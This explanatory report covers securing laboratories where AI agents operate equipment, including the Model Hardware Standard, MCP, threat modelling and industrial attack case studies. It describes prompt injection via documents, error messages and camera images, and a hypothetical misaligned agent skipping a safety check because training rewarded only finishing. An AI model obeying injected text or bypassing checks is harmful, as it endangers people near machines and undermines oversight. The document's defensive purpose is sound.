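# Securing laboratories in which AI agents control the equipment

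## How an AI agent operates laboratory equipment

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In a laboratory, those tools can move a robot arm, heat a bioreactor or open the shutter of an X-ray beam. This makes the laboratory a cyber-physical system, one in which software commands change the physical world. A wrong command can break an instrument, ruin an irreplaceable sample or injure someone near the machine.

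Computers ran laboratory equipment long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system, in 1990. King's robot Adam later formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its successor Eve searched for drugs, using each round of results to choose the next tests. Researchers now use the term "self-driving laboratory" for one that works this way, with software choosing the next experiment and automated equipment performing it. Usually experts set the procedure in advance and the software optimised within it. Coscientist, a 2023 system, was less constrained. Its language model planned chemical reactions, read the instruments' documentation and sent commands to a remote laboratory. Much of what is new in securing such a laboratory arises because a language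 model can compose sequences of commands that no engineer listed, and because it takes direction from ordinary text.

### One command, from the agent to the motor and back

The BCA assay is a standard test of how much protein a sample contains, using a reagent that turns a deeper purple the more protein there is. The biotechnology company Genentech automated it in a pilot project with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The setup used three machines: a liquid handler, which pipettes samples and reagent into a plate of small wells; a robot arm, which carries the plate; and a plate reader, which measures the colour from the light passing through each well. One pipetting step in such an assay illustrates the layers that most automated laboratories have in some form.

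The model produces only text. To put a sample into the plate, it writes a structured request that names a tool, such as "transfer liquid", and gives the source, destination, volume and flow rate. A program around the model, called the harness, picks out the request and passes it on. The right flow rate depends on the liquid. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilot projects by the software firm noze, Claude arrived at about 140 microlitres a second for water but only 10 for a solution of the protein albumin, because viscous liquids form bubbles.

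An AI agent commonly operates laboratory equipment through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for finding and calling software tools. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had been writing for every data source. Anthropic handed MCP to the Linux Foundation, a neutral body, in December 2025. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol specifically for instruments, describes how MCP's parts fit together. The host is the application that contains the model, and its client keeps a connection open to a server that offers the tools. Each tool comes with a schema, which is a formal list of the values it accepts, and a free-text description. The model reads this description when it decides what to call, so whoever writes it has some influence over the agent.

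Zhu and colleagues argue that MCP suits software better than it suits instruments. An instrument uses up reagents, may be busy for hours, needs one user at a time and can hurt people, and in their view an MCP schema can express none of this. That is a little too strong, since a schema can cap a number such as the flow rate, though such a cap doesn't show whether there is a plate under the pipette.

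The scheduler (which vendors also call an orchestrator or middleware) is software that tracks the plate, queues steps and shares instruments among experiments. In the assay, it reserves the liquid handler, holds the arm back until the pipettes are clear, and makes sure the reader is free before the plate arrives. It then hands the transfer to a driver, software that translates a general command into one that a particular instrument accepts.

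Drivers have to accommodate the mismatched equipment found in real laboratories. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic materials, has 28 devices of 16 types, and Zhu and colleagues note that each needed an adapter written by hand. In a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University, noze reports, the equipment was spread over three computers. The arm was controlled through job files, the liquid handler through a Windows scripting interface, and the plate reader only through an on-screen interface meant for a person.

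The layer below the driver is the instrument's own controller, a small computer that runs the manufacturer's firmware. It converts "10 microlitres a second" into motor movements, and during the incubation it switches a heater on and off to keep the plate at its set temperature. An instrument may also have an interlock, either in the controller or in separate wiring, that blocks an action while a safety condition is unmet, regardless of the software's commands. A common interlock stops the arm when the lid is open.

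Information about the result returns to the agent through the same software. A sensor registers the position of the pipette or the level of the liquid, and the controller passes the value to the driver, which sends it through the scheduler and the MCP server to the agent as a line of text or a camera image. The agent cannot observe the plate directly, so if the driver returns "done" as soon as the controller accepts a command, the agent will treat a transfer that drew up air as a success. A person assessing the laboratory should find out, for each instrument, whether "done" means that the machine accepted the command, that the motor moved, or that a sensor confirmed the result.

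A check covers only the commands that pass through the layer where it sits. For example, a limit in the MCP server does not apply to commands that a second program sends directly to the driver, while a limit in the firmware applies to commands from both the server and that program.

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, uses a version of this stack. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call MCP servers, which call Bluesky, a program that runs measurement plans. Bluesky controls the hardware through Ophyd, a library that represents each device as a software object, and Ophyd works through EPICS, a control system that many particle accelerators use. The paper recommends giving the agent tools that each complete a whole task and hiding the smaller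 ones. An agent that needs an image should call one tool that acquires an image at a given place, rather than move the motors, work the shutter and read the detector in separate calls, each of which it could get wrong or put in the wrong order. Direct access to single devices remains available as an exception, for diagnosis and setup.

Du and colleagues also warn about simultaneous commands. Harnesses often let a model call several tools in parallel, which is harmless for web searches but has unpredictable results with motors, so they recommend guards that mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands. They also write, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries."

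The path also includes the connection to the computer on which the model runs, which a diagram of the laboratory can easily leave out. Many laboratories keep instrument computers on an isolated network, so a model in a commercial cloud needs a way through. Du and colleagues recommend installing the agent's software on a machine inside that network and using a model that the institution provides or hosts itself. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) goes further and describes a local agent and an MCP interface that run entirely on the instrument's own workstation. A laboratory that uses an outside model should count the connection to it as part of its attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could influence the system without permission.

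### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic estimates that specialists typically take weeks or months to connect a laboratory's hardware. On 27 August 2026 the company released the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it says cuts the work to hours or minutes. MHS began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*, reports that MHS works with any company's language model and builds on MCP.

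MHS is built around a standard form of driver. Each driver reduces a device to a few basic commands, such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). It also lists the device on the network in a common format, so that agents and other devices can find it without a translator written for each pair.

A list of commands omits much of what an operator needs to know. For instance, a robot arm's weight affects how it can be moved safely, but that figure may exist only in a paper manual or a technician's memory. MHS drivers therefore contain tags for recording such facts in ordinary language. The user can fill in the tags or let an agent ask about the equipment and fill them in. The driver then uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic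 tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits. An agent new to the device reads the reference file first.

AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a similar arrangement. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, says that its builders divided each instrument's functions into small services, each with a uniform code interface and a natural-language description for a model to read.

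Using one reference file as both the agent's manual and the record of safety limits is practical, but both depend on what somebody typed. If a technician leaves out a limit or enters it in the wrong unit, the driver cannot correct the error, although the instrument's firmware may still refuse the command. An assessor can compare the file with the manufacturer's manual line by line, and should also find out who can edit the tags, including whether the agent can do so.

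An agent can operate an MHS device by calling tools through MCP, by typing commands on a command line, or by writing code files that chain together driver commands for several devices. If a laboratory puts its approval step in the MCP server, commands sent from the command line or code files won't require approval unless the driver has its own approval step.

MHS was a research preview at launch, open by application, and Forlini counted only a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers with early access. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described it as a research preview, with open-source release to come later. When noze looked on 29 August, no standard text, licence, conformance tests or written security model was public. An assessor therefore cannot yet tell from the label "supports MHS" how a driver enforces its limits, or what it does when a limit is missing, so somebody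 has to test the driver itself. Older instrument protocols such as SiLA 2 have public specifications, but their designers intended them for conventional programs.

MHS does not yet cover hardware without a programming interface. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote a driver to connect its plate reader, which could only be operated through a screen, and noze puts the work on all the drivers and the software that coordinates them at about eight hours. A laboratory that can add an instrument in a day can make a recent security assessment outdated just as quickly, so a new driver ought to trigger a new review.

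### Deciding each step, or writing a script

Agents use these layers in two ways. One is step-by-step operation, in which the agent reads each result before choosing the next command. Anthropic reports that an agent at the University of Washington supervises a qPCR machine, which copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and halts it when the curves on the screen reach the right point. The Carnegie Mellon agent's first plate gave a poor curve because the highest concentration was too strong. According to noze, the agent discarded the plate, halved that concentration and ran a fresh plate without asking anyone.

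In scripted operation, the agent writes a program that runs without it. Anthropic watched Claude nudge a laser, check through a camera how the beam had moved, and try again, until it could write a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra, which builds quantum computers out of single atoms, has published the best figures on this approach. Its lasers must hold a precise frequency and sometimes lose it. Four people had spent several months on a recovery script that worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra then had four Claude instances work in a cycle: one proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the live laser, and one read the log. After hundreds of passes overnight, the script needed about six seconds. In a later test with no agent involved, it recovered the laser 695 times out of 700.

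When an agent decides each step during a run, anything it reads can change what it does next. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text or images where the agent will read them and take them for instructions. These can reach the agent at any point in the run through file names, error messages, documents and camera pictures. A reviewer cannot approve the run beforehand because the sequence of steps does not exist yet. The reviewer can approve only the range of commands the agent may use, so another part of the system has to check every call as it comes.

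People can read a script before it runs, test it in simulation, save the approved version, and confirm on the day that the file on the machine still matches it. AutoDNA automates part of this. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that AutoDNA runs its agents' instrument code in a simulation first, which might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument.

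Scripts also have weaknesses. A flaw that reviewers miss recurs in every run, perhaps at night, with no agent or person there to notice odd readings. An attacker would instead target the script while it is being written or where the laboratory stores it. Some scripts also respond to instrument readings. QuEra's final version is a decision tree that uses them to select its next action, so a false reading could still steer it, though only along branches that a reviewer had the chance to inspect. The agent also usually has to experiment to produce a script. QuEra's agents worked on the real laser, unattended, through the night. A laboratory that intends to run only approved scripts will therefore still have a development phase in which an agent chooses the commands, and the safeguards have to be in place for that phase too.

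Some systems fall between full agent control and fixed scripts. Du and colleagues describe a harness at the Advanced Photon Source that can hand the whole workflow to the agent or run fixed logic that consults a language model at set points. Text can alter a physical action at each consultation, even though the surrounding code is fixed. For stable procedures, the case for a reviewed script seems strong even without QuEra's numbers, which measure reliability rather than resistance to attack.

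*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Where a procedure is stable, a reviewed script is the safer choice, though that is an argument from design: QuEra's numbers measure reliability, and nobody attacked the script.")*

### Where agents run equipment in 2026

Agents now do experimental work in companies, universities and national laboratories, each usually limited to one kind of experiment, with people nearby. The Advanced Photon Source has used them at two of its X-ray microscopy stations. Du and colleagues describe the field as moving from demonstrations towards production use.

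The largest published campaign paired an OpenAI model with the automated cloud laboratory of Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40% compared with the best earlier result. The campaign took two months and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo also sells the equipment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes carts that can operate more than 100 instruments, a service through which outside scientists submit experiments remotely, and a $47-million installation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. PNNL also has its own agent, AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's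 goal into instructions for a particular robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

AutoDNA, which its builders described in *Nature* in November 2026, carried out 11,382 hardware operations in one cycle of writing data into DNA and reading it back. Turner points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, refilled supplies and stepped in after a few equipment failures. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which runs overnight, also relies on people to handle failures. When a rack jams, work halts and a graduate student gets an alert, then tries to fix the problem from home using the laboratory's cameras. This remote access also gives attackers another way into the laboratory's systems.

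The word "autonomous" does not reliably indicate how much a language model controls. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on a robotic system whose images an AI system analyses, but analysing images does not give the AI system control of the robots. An assessor should ask which program issues the commands. The answer may change soon in many ordinary laboratories, because equipment makers such as Tecan and Universal Robots are adding or plan to add MHS support.

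### Three sources of harm

An agent can send a harmful command for three reasons. Such a command might, for example, drive the robot arm into the plate reader while the reader's drawer is shut.

A **compromised agent** is one whose behaviour an outsider has altered or redirected. The outsider might have planted instructions in a document the agent read, or falsified the reading that showed the drawer as open. A **misaligned agent** pursues something its operators did not want, without an outsider's influence. It might have skipped a slow check of the drawer because its training had rewarded only finishing the assay. An **honest mistake** is a misjudgement that involves neither an attacker nor a wrong goal. At Genentech, for example, Claude mistook errors caused by foam for software faults.

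A dangerous command may come from an honest mistake, an outsider or a misaligned agent, and the log may show the same command in each case. A limit in the driver or an interlock on the drawer stops the command whatever its cause, which is a good reason to build those protections before anyone has settled which danger is the most likely. An agent that makes an honest mistake does not try to get around a barrier, though it may get past a weak one if it keeps retrying. An outsider will look for gaps on purpose and may choose a time when the building is empty. A misaligned agent may also look for gaps, and it has legitimate access and detailed knowledge of the equipment.

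The repair also depends on whether the agent was compromised, misaligned or mistaken. After a compromise, the laboratory has to find how the intruder got in, close that route and replace any passwords or keys the agent held. Those steps don't fix misalignment. Every copy of the same model may share the fault, so the operators may have to withdraw the model or restrict what it can do. A mistake may require only a better description of the instrument or a sensor on a drawer. If investigators conclude too early that the agent made a mistake, they can leave an intruder in place, so they need records of what the agent read as well as what it commanded.

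## List the physical harms first, and learn from industrial incidents

An assessor can start with the damage a laboratory's machines could do or with the flaws in its software. Starting with the flaws is easier because manufacturers and government agencies already publish them in security advisories, which describe the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Most advisories include a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An assessor could look up every instrument and work through the flaws from the highest score down.

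The resulting order is a poor guide to physical danger. A CVSS score reflects what an intruder could do to a computer's data and functions, so the computer behind a plate reader and the one behind a furnace can have the same score. Version 4 of the system lets users adjust a score for physical danger, but the score in an advisory normally doesn't include that adjustment. An instrument that no security researcher has examined has no score. An agent can also cause harm by mistake without any security flaw, because it already has permission to send commands.

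Starting with the possible harms avoids these gaps. The assessor works out the worst thing each machine could do if it received the wrong commands, ranks the machines by severity, and then looks for how such commands could reach them. The ranking is the same whether the commands come from an outsider, a misaligned agent or a mistaken one.

Safety engineers usually weigh severity against likelihood, but any figure for likelihood in a laboratory run by agents would be mostly guesswork. Engineers know how often a valve sticks because they have records of thousands of valves, whereas agents have operated laboratories only for a short time, and attackers choose when to act. Estimates of likelihood are more useful for choosing between machines that could do similar harm. A list of worst cases can still send money towards disasters that never happen, as some engineers will object.

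### What each machine can release or move

The assessor should walk through the room with the people who load, repair and clean the machines, and write down what each machine can release or move. Heat is usually easy to find. The lid of a machine that copies DNA can burn a hand, and a heater left on under an empty vessel can start a fire. Pressure builds up in autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, and in any sealed vessel that gets warm. Moving parts include robot arms and centrifuge rotors, which keep spinning for a while after someone cuts the power. Dangerous light can come from lasers (some at wavelengths the eye can't see), ultraviolet lamps and X-ray beams. Electrophoresis, which uses a current to drive molecules through a gel, can need hundreds of volts.

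Chemicals and biological material are harder to list because they change from one experiment to the next. A liquid handler that moves water and protein solution today may move a flammable solvent or an infectious sample next month. If an agent chooses the experiments, the entry should name the most dangerous material the machine can reach, even if the current protocol doesn't use it.

The list should also include who is near the equipment, and when. A technician may reach into the liquid handler several times a day to refill pipette tips. A cleaner may walk past the robot arm at nine in the evening, when the only person watching the run is at home. It also helps to note how quickly harm would follow a command. Someone may have an hour to notice that an incubator is starting to overheat, but only a fraction of a second to react to a moving arm.

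The assessor then lists what already prevents the harm, in two columns. The first is for protections that work regardless of the software, such as a pressure relief valve, a thermal fuse, or a door switch wired directly to the motor's power. The second is for protections that depend on software, such as limits in a driver and warnings on a screen. The first ranking should count only protections that work without software, because its purpose is to judge what happens when the software fails.

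Two kinds of harm are easy to miss because the machine doesn't do anything dramatic. It may stop while cooling a reaction or keeping irreplaceable cells alive, or it may produce a wrong result that somebody believes. *The Attack Surface of Wet Lab Automation* (Dalal, Oren and colleagues, 2023) warns that an attack on a robotic liquid handler could disturb biological protocols, affect medical products and alter test results. An altered test result may harm a patient who has never been near the laboratory.

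### A ranking for three machines

The table below uses invented machines and invented scores. Each machine has one known software flaw.

| Machine | Worst credible physical harm | Protection that works without software | CVSS score | Rank by CVSS | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate reader | Pinched finger in the drawer | Weak drawer motor | 9.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Heated reaction vessel | Burst vessel, burns, escaping solvent | Relief valve and thermal fuse | 7.5 | 2 | 2 |
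| Robot arm beside an open bench | Blow to a person's head or hand | None: the speed limit is a software setting | 5.4 | 3 | 1 |

The plate reader has the highest CVSS score of the three machines because anyone on the network could use its flaw to take over its computer. The arm has the lowest because its flaw only helps someone who has already logged in. The order reverses when the machines are ranked by risk of injury to the person at the bench, because only the arm has no physical protection between a bad command and an injury.

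The harm ranking depends on details that an assessor can get only by inspecting the laboratory. If the relief valve were missing or vented towards the bench, the reaction vessel would rank first. If the laboratory fenced off the arm and fitted a gate switch that cuts its power, the arm would rank lower.

The 9.8 still matters because the reader may share a network with the arm. If it does, an intruder could take over the reader's computer and use it to reach the arm. The reader's flaw would then belong in the arm's entry and have the same priority. A list of machines doesn't show such routes, so the next step is to draw how the machines communicate.

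### Data flows, trust boundaries and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows a laboratory's programs, devices, people and data stores, with arrows for the information and commands that pass between them. The assessor then marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. In the protein assay, these boundaries separate the laboratory's network from the company that hosts the model, the agent from the documents it reads, and the instruments from their manufacturers' technicians.

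STRIDE is a checklist for finding what could go wrong at each part of the diagram. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing** is posing as another person, program or device. A program that passes itself off as the scheduler could send commands to the liquid handler.
- **Tampering** is changing data or commands without permission, for example raising the arm's speed limit in its reference file.
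- **Repudiation** is being able to deny an action because no reliable record exists. If every command in the log appears under one shared account, nobody can show whether the agent, a technician or the manufacturer sent it.
- **Information disclosure** is the exposure of data to someone who shouldn't have it, such as unpublished results or a patient's genome.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable. A driver that stops responding may leave a plate on the heater.
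- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers that nobody granted. An account that may only read an instrument's settings might find a way to change them.

In *Highlighting Vulnerabilities in a Genomics Biocybersecurity Lab*, Sheldon, Brown-Cantrell and colleagues (2025) applied STRIDE to a real laboratory. The HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology in Alabama had set up the laboratory for research and training in a room of about 114 square metres, with working equipment from several manufacturers. The equipment took a sample from DNA extraction through preparation and quality control to the sequencer, the machine that reads the DNA.

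The researchers first toured HudsonAlpha's sequencing campus, where staff explained each device and how technicians use it. They then met the laboratory's staff weekly while drawing the diagrams. They took the notation for the diagrams' symbols from a playbook on medical devices by the research organisation MITRE. When a tour or interview revealed something new about the network, they revised the earlier steps.

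The finished diagram had too many flows to examine them all, so the researchers picked out those that carried valuable data or that the laboratory depended on, and asked HudsonAlpha's specialists to confirm the choice. They then applied STRIDE to those flows and to every component. They saved time by using a table in the MITRE playbook that shows which of the six STRIDE categories apply to each kind of component. They identified more than 200 threats.

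They considered their finding about manufacturers the most interesting. A sequencer may have to be reachable from its maker's network for updates and maintenance, and some makers use remote-control software on the workstation beside it. The laboratory's firewall rules have to allow these connections. An assessor should therefore put each manufacturer on the diagram as an outside party, find out when its connection is open, and check who can close it. The laboratory can keep the connection off except during agreed maintenance.

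A trusted supplier belongs on the diagram because attackers could use its updates to deliver malicious software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that officers of Russia's security service hid malicious software in legitimate updates for industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014. They allegedly used this and other methods to reach more than 17,000 devices. No court has tested the allegations.

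Sheldon and colleagues also tested a sequencer that HudsonAlpha had retired from production, and found no exploitable flaw. This is only weak evidence that sequencers are secure. The manufacturer had not installed the machine for use in that room, and the researchers suspected that an incomplete set-up caused some of its odd responses. The detailed technical documents were behind a paywall, and HudsonAlpha could not get them any more easily than the researchers could. A laboratory has the most influence over access to such documents before it buys a machine, when it can make them a condition of the purchase.

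Their method needs two changes before it suits a laboratory run by agents. They prioritised threats by the value of the data and the needs of the operation, with lost money, research and privacy in mind, so a threat that could crush someone's hand would not necessarily rank high. The harm list fixes this if the assessor links each threat to the listed harm it could cause. For the robot arm, the assessor starts at the motor and follows the arrows backwards to everyone and everything that could make the arm move.

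The agent also has to go on the diagram, with an arrow for every source of text and images it reads. STRIDE covers prompt injection reasonably well, as tampering with the agent's input that can lead to elevation of privilege. It is poorly suited to catching a wrong command that the agent sends through the proper channel with valid permission, because nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything or exceeded their privileges. An assessor who used STRIDE alone could overlook such mistakes.

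### How commands became damage

Attackers targeted computer-controlled industrial equipment long before laboratories had AI agents. Four incidents from 2000 to 2017 show how a malicious command can lead to physical damage, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The oldest and best documented of these incidents took place in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. A man who had supervised the installation of radio-controlled sewage equipment there turned it against the local council, which had refused him a job. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008), which draws on the court records, reports that he drove around the area on at least 46 occasions, using stolen radio equipment to send commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life.

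The council had no security policies or defences for the system, and the attacker's equipment could pose as one of its own pumping stations. On the last night, he switched off the alarms at four stations. For weeks, the staff had blamed the faults on a bad installation, which was a sensible guess for a new system. They became suspicious when the settings kept changing even after they had reinstalled all the software. An engineer then recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was behind it.

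At the trial, the man argued that system malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages. The recorded traffic and the times stored on the laptop police found in his car helped convict him. The engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage afterwards recommended that such systems record every access and command. Laboratories also have contractors and students who leave, and their access should end that day.

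Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. The malware got into the enrichment plant even though the plant had no direct connection to the internet, and operators saw normal readings while the machines were failing. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to 'Massive' Real World Damage* quotes the journalist Kim Zetter, who calls Stuxnet the first confirmed case in which a wholly digital attack destroyed equipment. She attributes it to the United States and Israel. Maroochy doesn't count as such a case because the pumps survived.

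For a defender, the false readings matter most. The people watching the process got their information through the system that the attackers controlled. An agent is in the same position, because it receives only what the driver and controller report. A cheap thermometer or vibration sensor on a separate connection would let a laboratory check those reports.

Zetter's second confirmed case was an attack on a German steel mill. The attackers entered through the office network and reached the systems that controlled production. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, said in a report cited by PBS that the resulting failures prevented a controlled shutdown of a blast furnace, and that the plant suffered "massive damage". The separation between the offices and the plant had failed, and so had the means of stopping the furnace safely. Defenders need a way to stop a dangerous process even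 when the normal controls fail.

It would be unwise to draw much more from the steel mill incident. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014) is based on the only public report, which did not name the plant, so outsiders cannot check what failed first or whether the attackers meant to wreck the furnace.

The 2017 Triton attack targeted a safety system. Refineries have separate controllers that detect dangerous conditions and halt the process. *Four Russian Government Employees Charged* describes the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute who, with others, allegedly installed malware on these controllers at a foreign refinery. The malware would have let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally, which could have damaged it and injured people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery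 down twice.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places the refinery in Saudi Arabia and attributes the shutdown to a failed check on the controllers' code. The safety system failed closed, meaning that it stopped when the check did not succeed. This protected the refinery, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. But the attackers had already got into the system meant to be the last defence, and better-written malware might have passed the check. A laboratory should find out whether anyone can change its safety devices over the same network as the machines they protect. It should also investigate any unexplained safety stop before restarting.

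### The attack that may have been a typing error

In February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,000, and changed it back. The county sheriff announced that somebody had tried to do harm through remote access, and news organisations around the world reported an attempt to poison a town.

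Two years later, the FBI told CyberScoop that it had been "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion caused the incident (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). Oldsmar's former city manager called it a "non-event" and said it was probably caused by the same employee who had become a hero for noticing it. Analysts at a security information centre for water utilities had already suggested that someone trying to change 100 to 110 might have left the old zeros in place and entered 11,000 by mistake.

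The FBI's statement doesn't prove that there was no intruder, and the sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open. But by then officials had spent two years citing Oldsmar in congressional hearings and in support of new regulations. A case study from CyOTE (2025), a US programme on attacks against energy and industrial systems, still treats the incident as an attack and identifies six techniques the attacker used. An assessor who relied on that study alone would have no reason to doubt that an attack took place.

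Anyone who cites an incident to justify a safeguard should look for the investigators' latest statement, since the first press conference is often wrong. In this case, the choice of safeguards hardly depends on whether the change was made by an intruder or by accident. CyOTE reports that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels, and that officials expected the change to take 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. A limit that blocked any dose near 11,000 would have prevented the change in either case.

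### When the laboratory is the target

The clearest case of harm from an attack on a laboratory involved ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays, rather than a harmful command to a machine. In June 2024, criminals used it against Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Digital Health News' *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

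The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the hospital's investigation into one patient's death found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The published details don't show how much difference the wait made.

Counts of the other injuries have changed over time. The first official figures, in November 2024, listed five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Digital Health News later cited NHS data showing two severe cases and 11 moderate ones. The BBC later reported nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which harmed patients: one severely, 14 moderately and the rest slightly. The counts of severe cases may differ because they cover different areas or use different definitions.

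The Synnovis incident is the reason to include the column for what happens when a machine stops. A research laboratory with no patients may have little to enter in that column. A laboratory that runs diagnostic tests, makes material for a clinical trial or keeps the only copy of a cell line should work out how long it can be out of action before someone is harmed, and who would do its work in the meantime.

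### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The most thoroughly investigated recent attack took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes coordinated sabotage at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers damaged controllers where the farms connect to the grid, so the grid operator could no longer control the farms remotely, though they kept producing electricity. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to erase the plant's data.

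CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, described an attack on a second, smaller heating plant that the first report had left out. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. Operators restored the equipment quickly and nobody lost heating. The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had come in through a private mobile network, which connects remote equipment without using the public internet. The network let any device on it communicate with any other, a configuration that CERT Polska found was common in Poland. Some laboratory instruments also have a mobile connection for the manufacturer's use. An assessor should look for one and ask the provider to confirm that the devices on it cannot reach each other.

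Attackers can gain access long before they cause damage. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure behind the December attacks largely matched that of a group known as Dragonfly or Berserk Bear. The US indictment had accused members of the same group of gaining access to energy companies between 2012 and 2017. The Polish attacks were the first destructive ones publicly attributed to the group.

In the summer of 2026, attackers targeted water systems in the United States. The reported scale varies by source and date. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, puts the number of systems in Minnesota at more than 30, according to state officials. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reports possible intrusions in at least 12 states. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*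 gives the federal cybersecurity agency's figure of more than 100 systems.

The attacks had small physical effects. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities took their control systems offline and ran the equipment by hand. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The type of plant and the devices involved are still unknown, so defenders can't yet learn much from this case.

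AI was used in some of these attacks, though its contribution to the physical effects is unclear. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies saw reconnaissance and preparation, and did not say who was responsible. Sabin connects the warning to the water attacks because both involved the same kind of device. In November, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026) summarised Switzerland's first confirmed intrusions by attackers using AI agents. The attackers broke into four of five organisations, including two operators of critical infrastructure, but caused no major disruption.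 None of these accounts establishes that an AI-assisted attack destroyed equipment or injured anyone.

Obscurity has given laboratories some protection. Few attackers know the commands of a particular liquid handler, and learning them used to be tedious. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to obtain an industrial device or study its manuals before they could target it. AI shortens that work, presumably for laboratory instruments as well, so the harm list should not treat an instrument as safer because it is unusual.

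### How far the lessons apply to laboratories

None of the attacks on industrial plants took place in a research laboratory, and Dalal and colleagues describe what a hypothetical attack on liquid handlers could do. A laboratory also holds far less energy and material than a steelworks or a sewage system, so its worst accident would usually hurt only the people in one room. Copying a refinery's security programme would be a mistake for most laboratories.

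Laboratory technicians are much closer to the machines than refinery operators, who spend much of their time in a control room. A technician may be leaning over the robot. They also have less time to intervene. In Oldsmar, an employee noticed a wrong number and corrected it about a day before the affected water could have reached anyone's tap, but nobody can correct a robot arm that is already swinging. Human supervision, which worked well in several of the industrial cases, is therefore weak protection against the fastest harms on a laboratory's list.

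The refinery in the Triton attack had a safety system separate from its ordinary controls, and even that was vulnerable. Many laboratory instruments have only the limits in their own firmware, sometimes supplemented by a switch on the lid. For every entry that could seriously injure someone, the assessor should identify at least one protection that no command from the agent's side of the network can change. If there isn't one, the agent should not control that machine while people are within reach.

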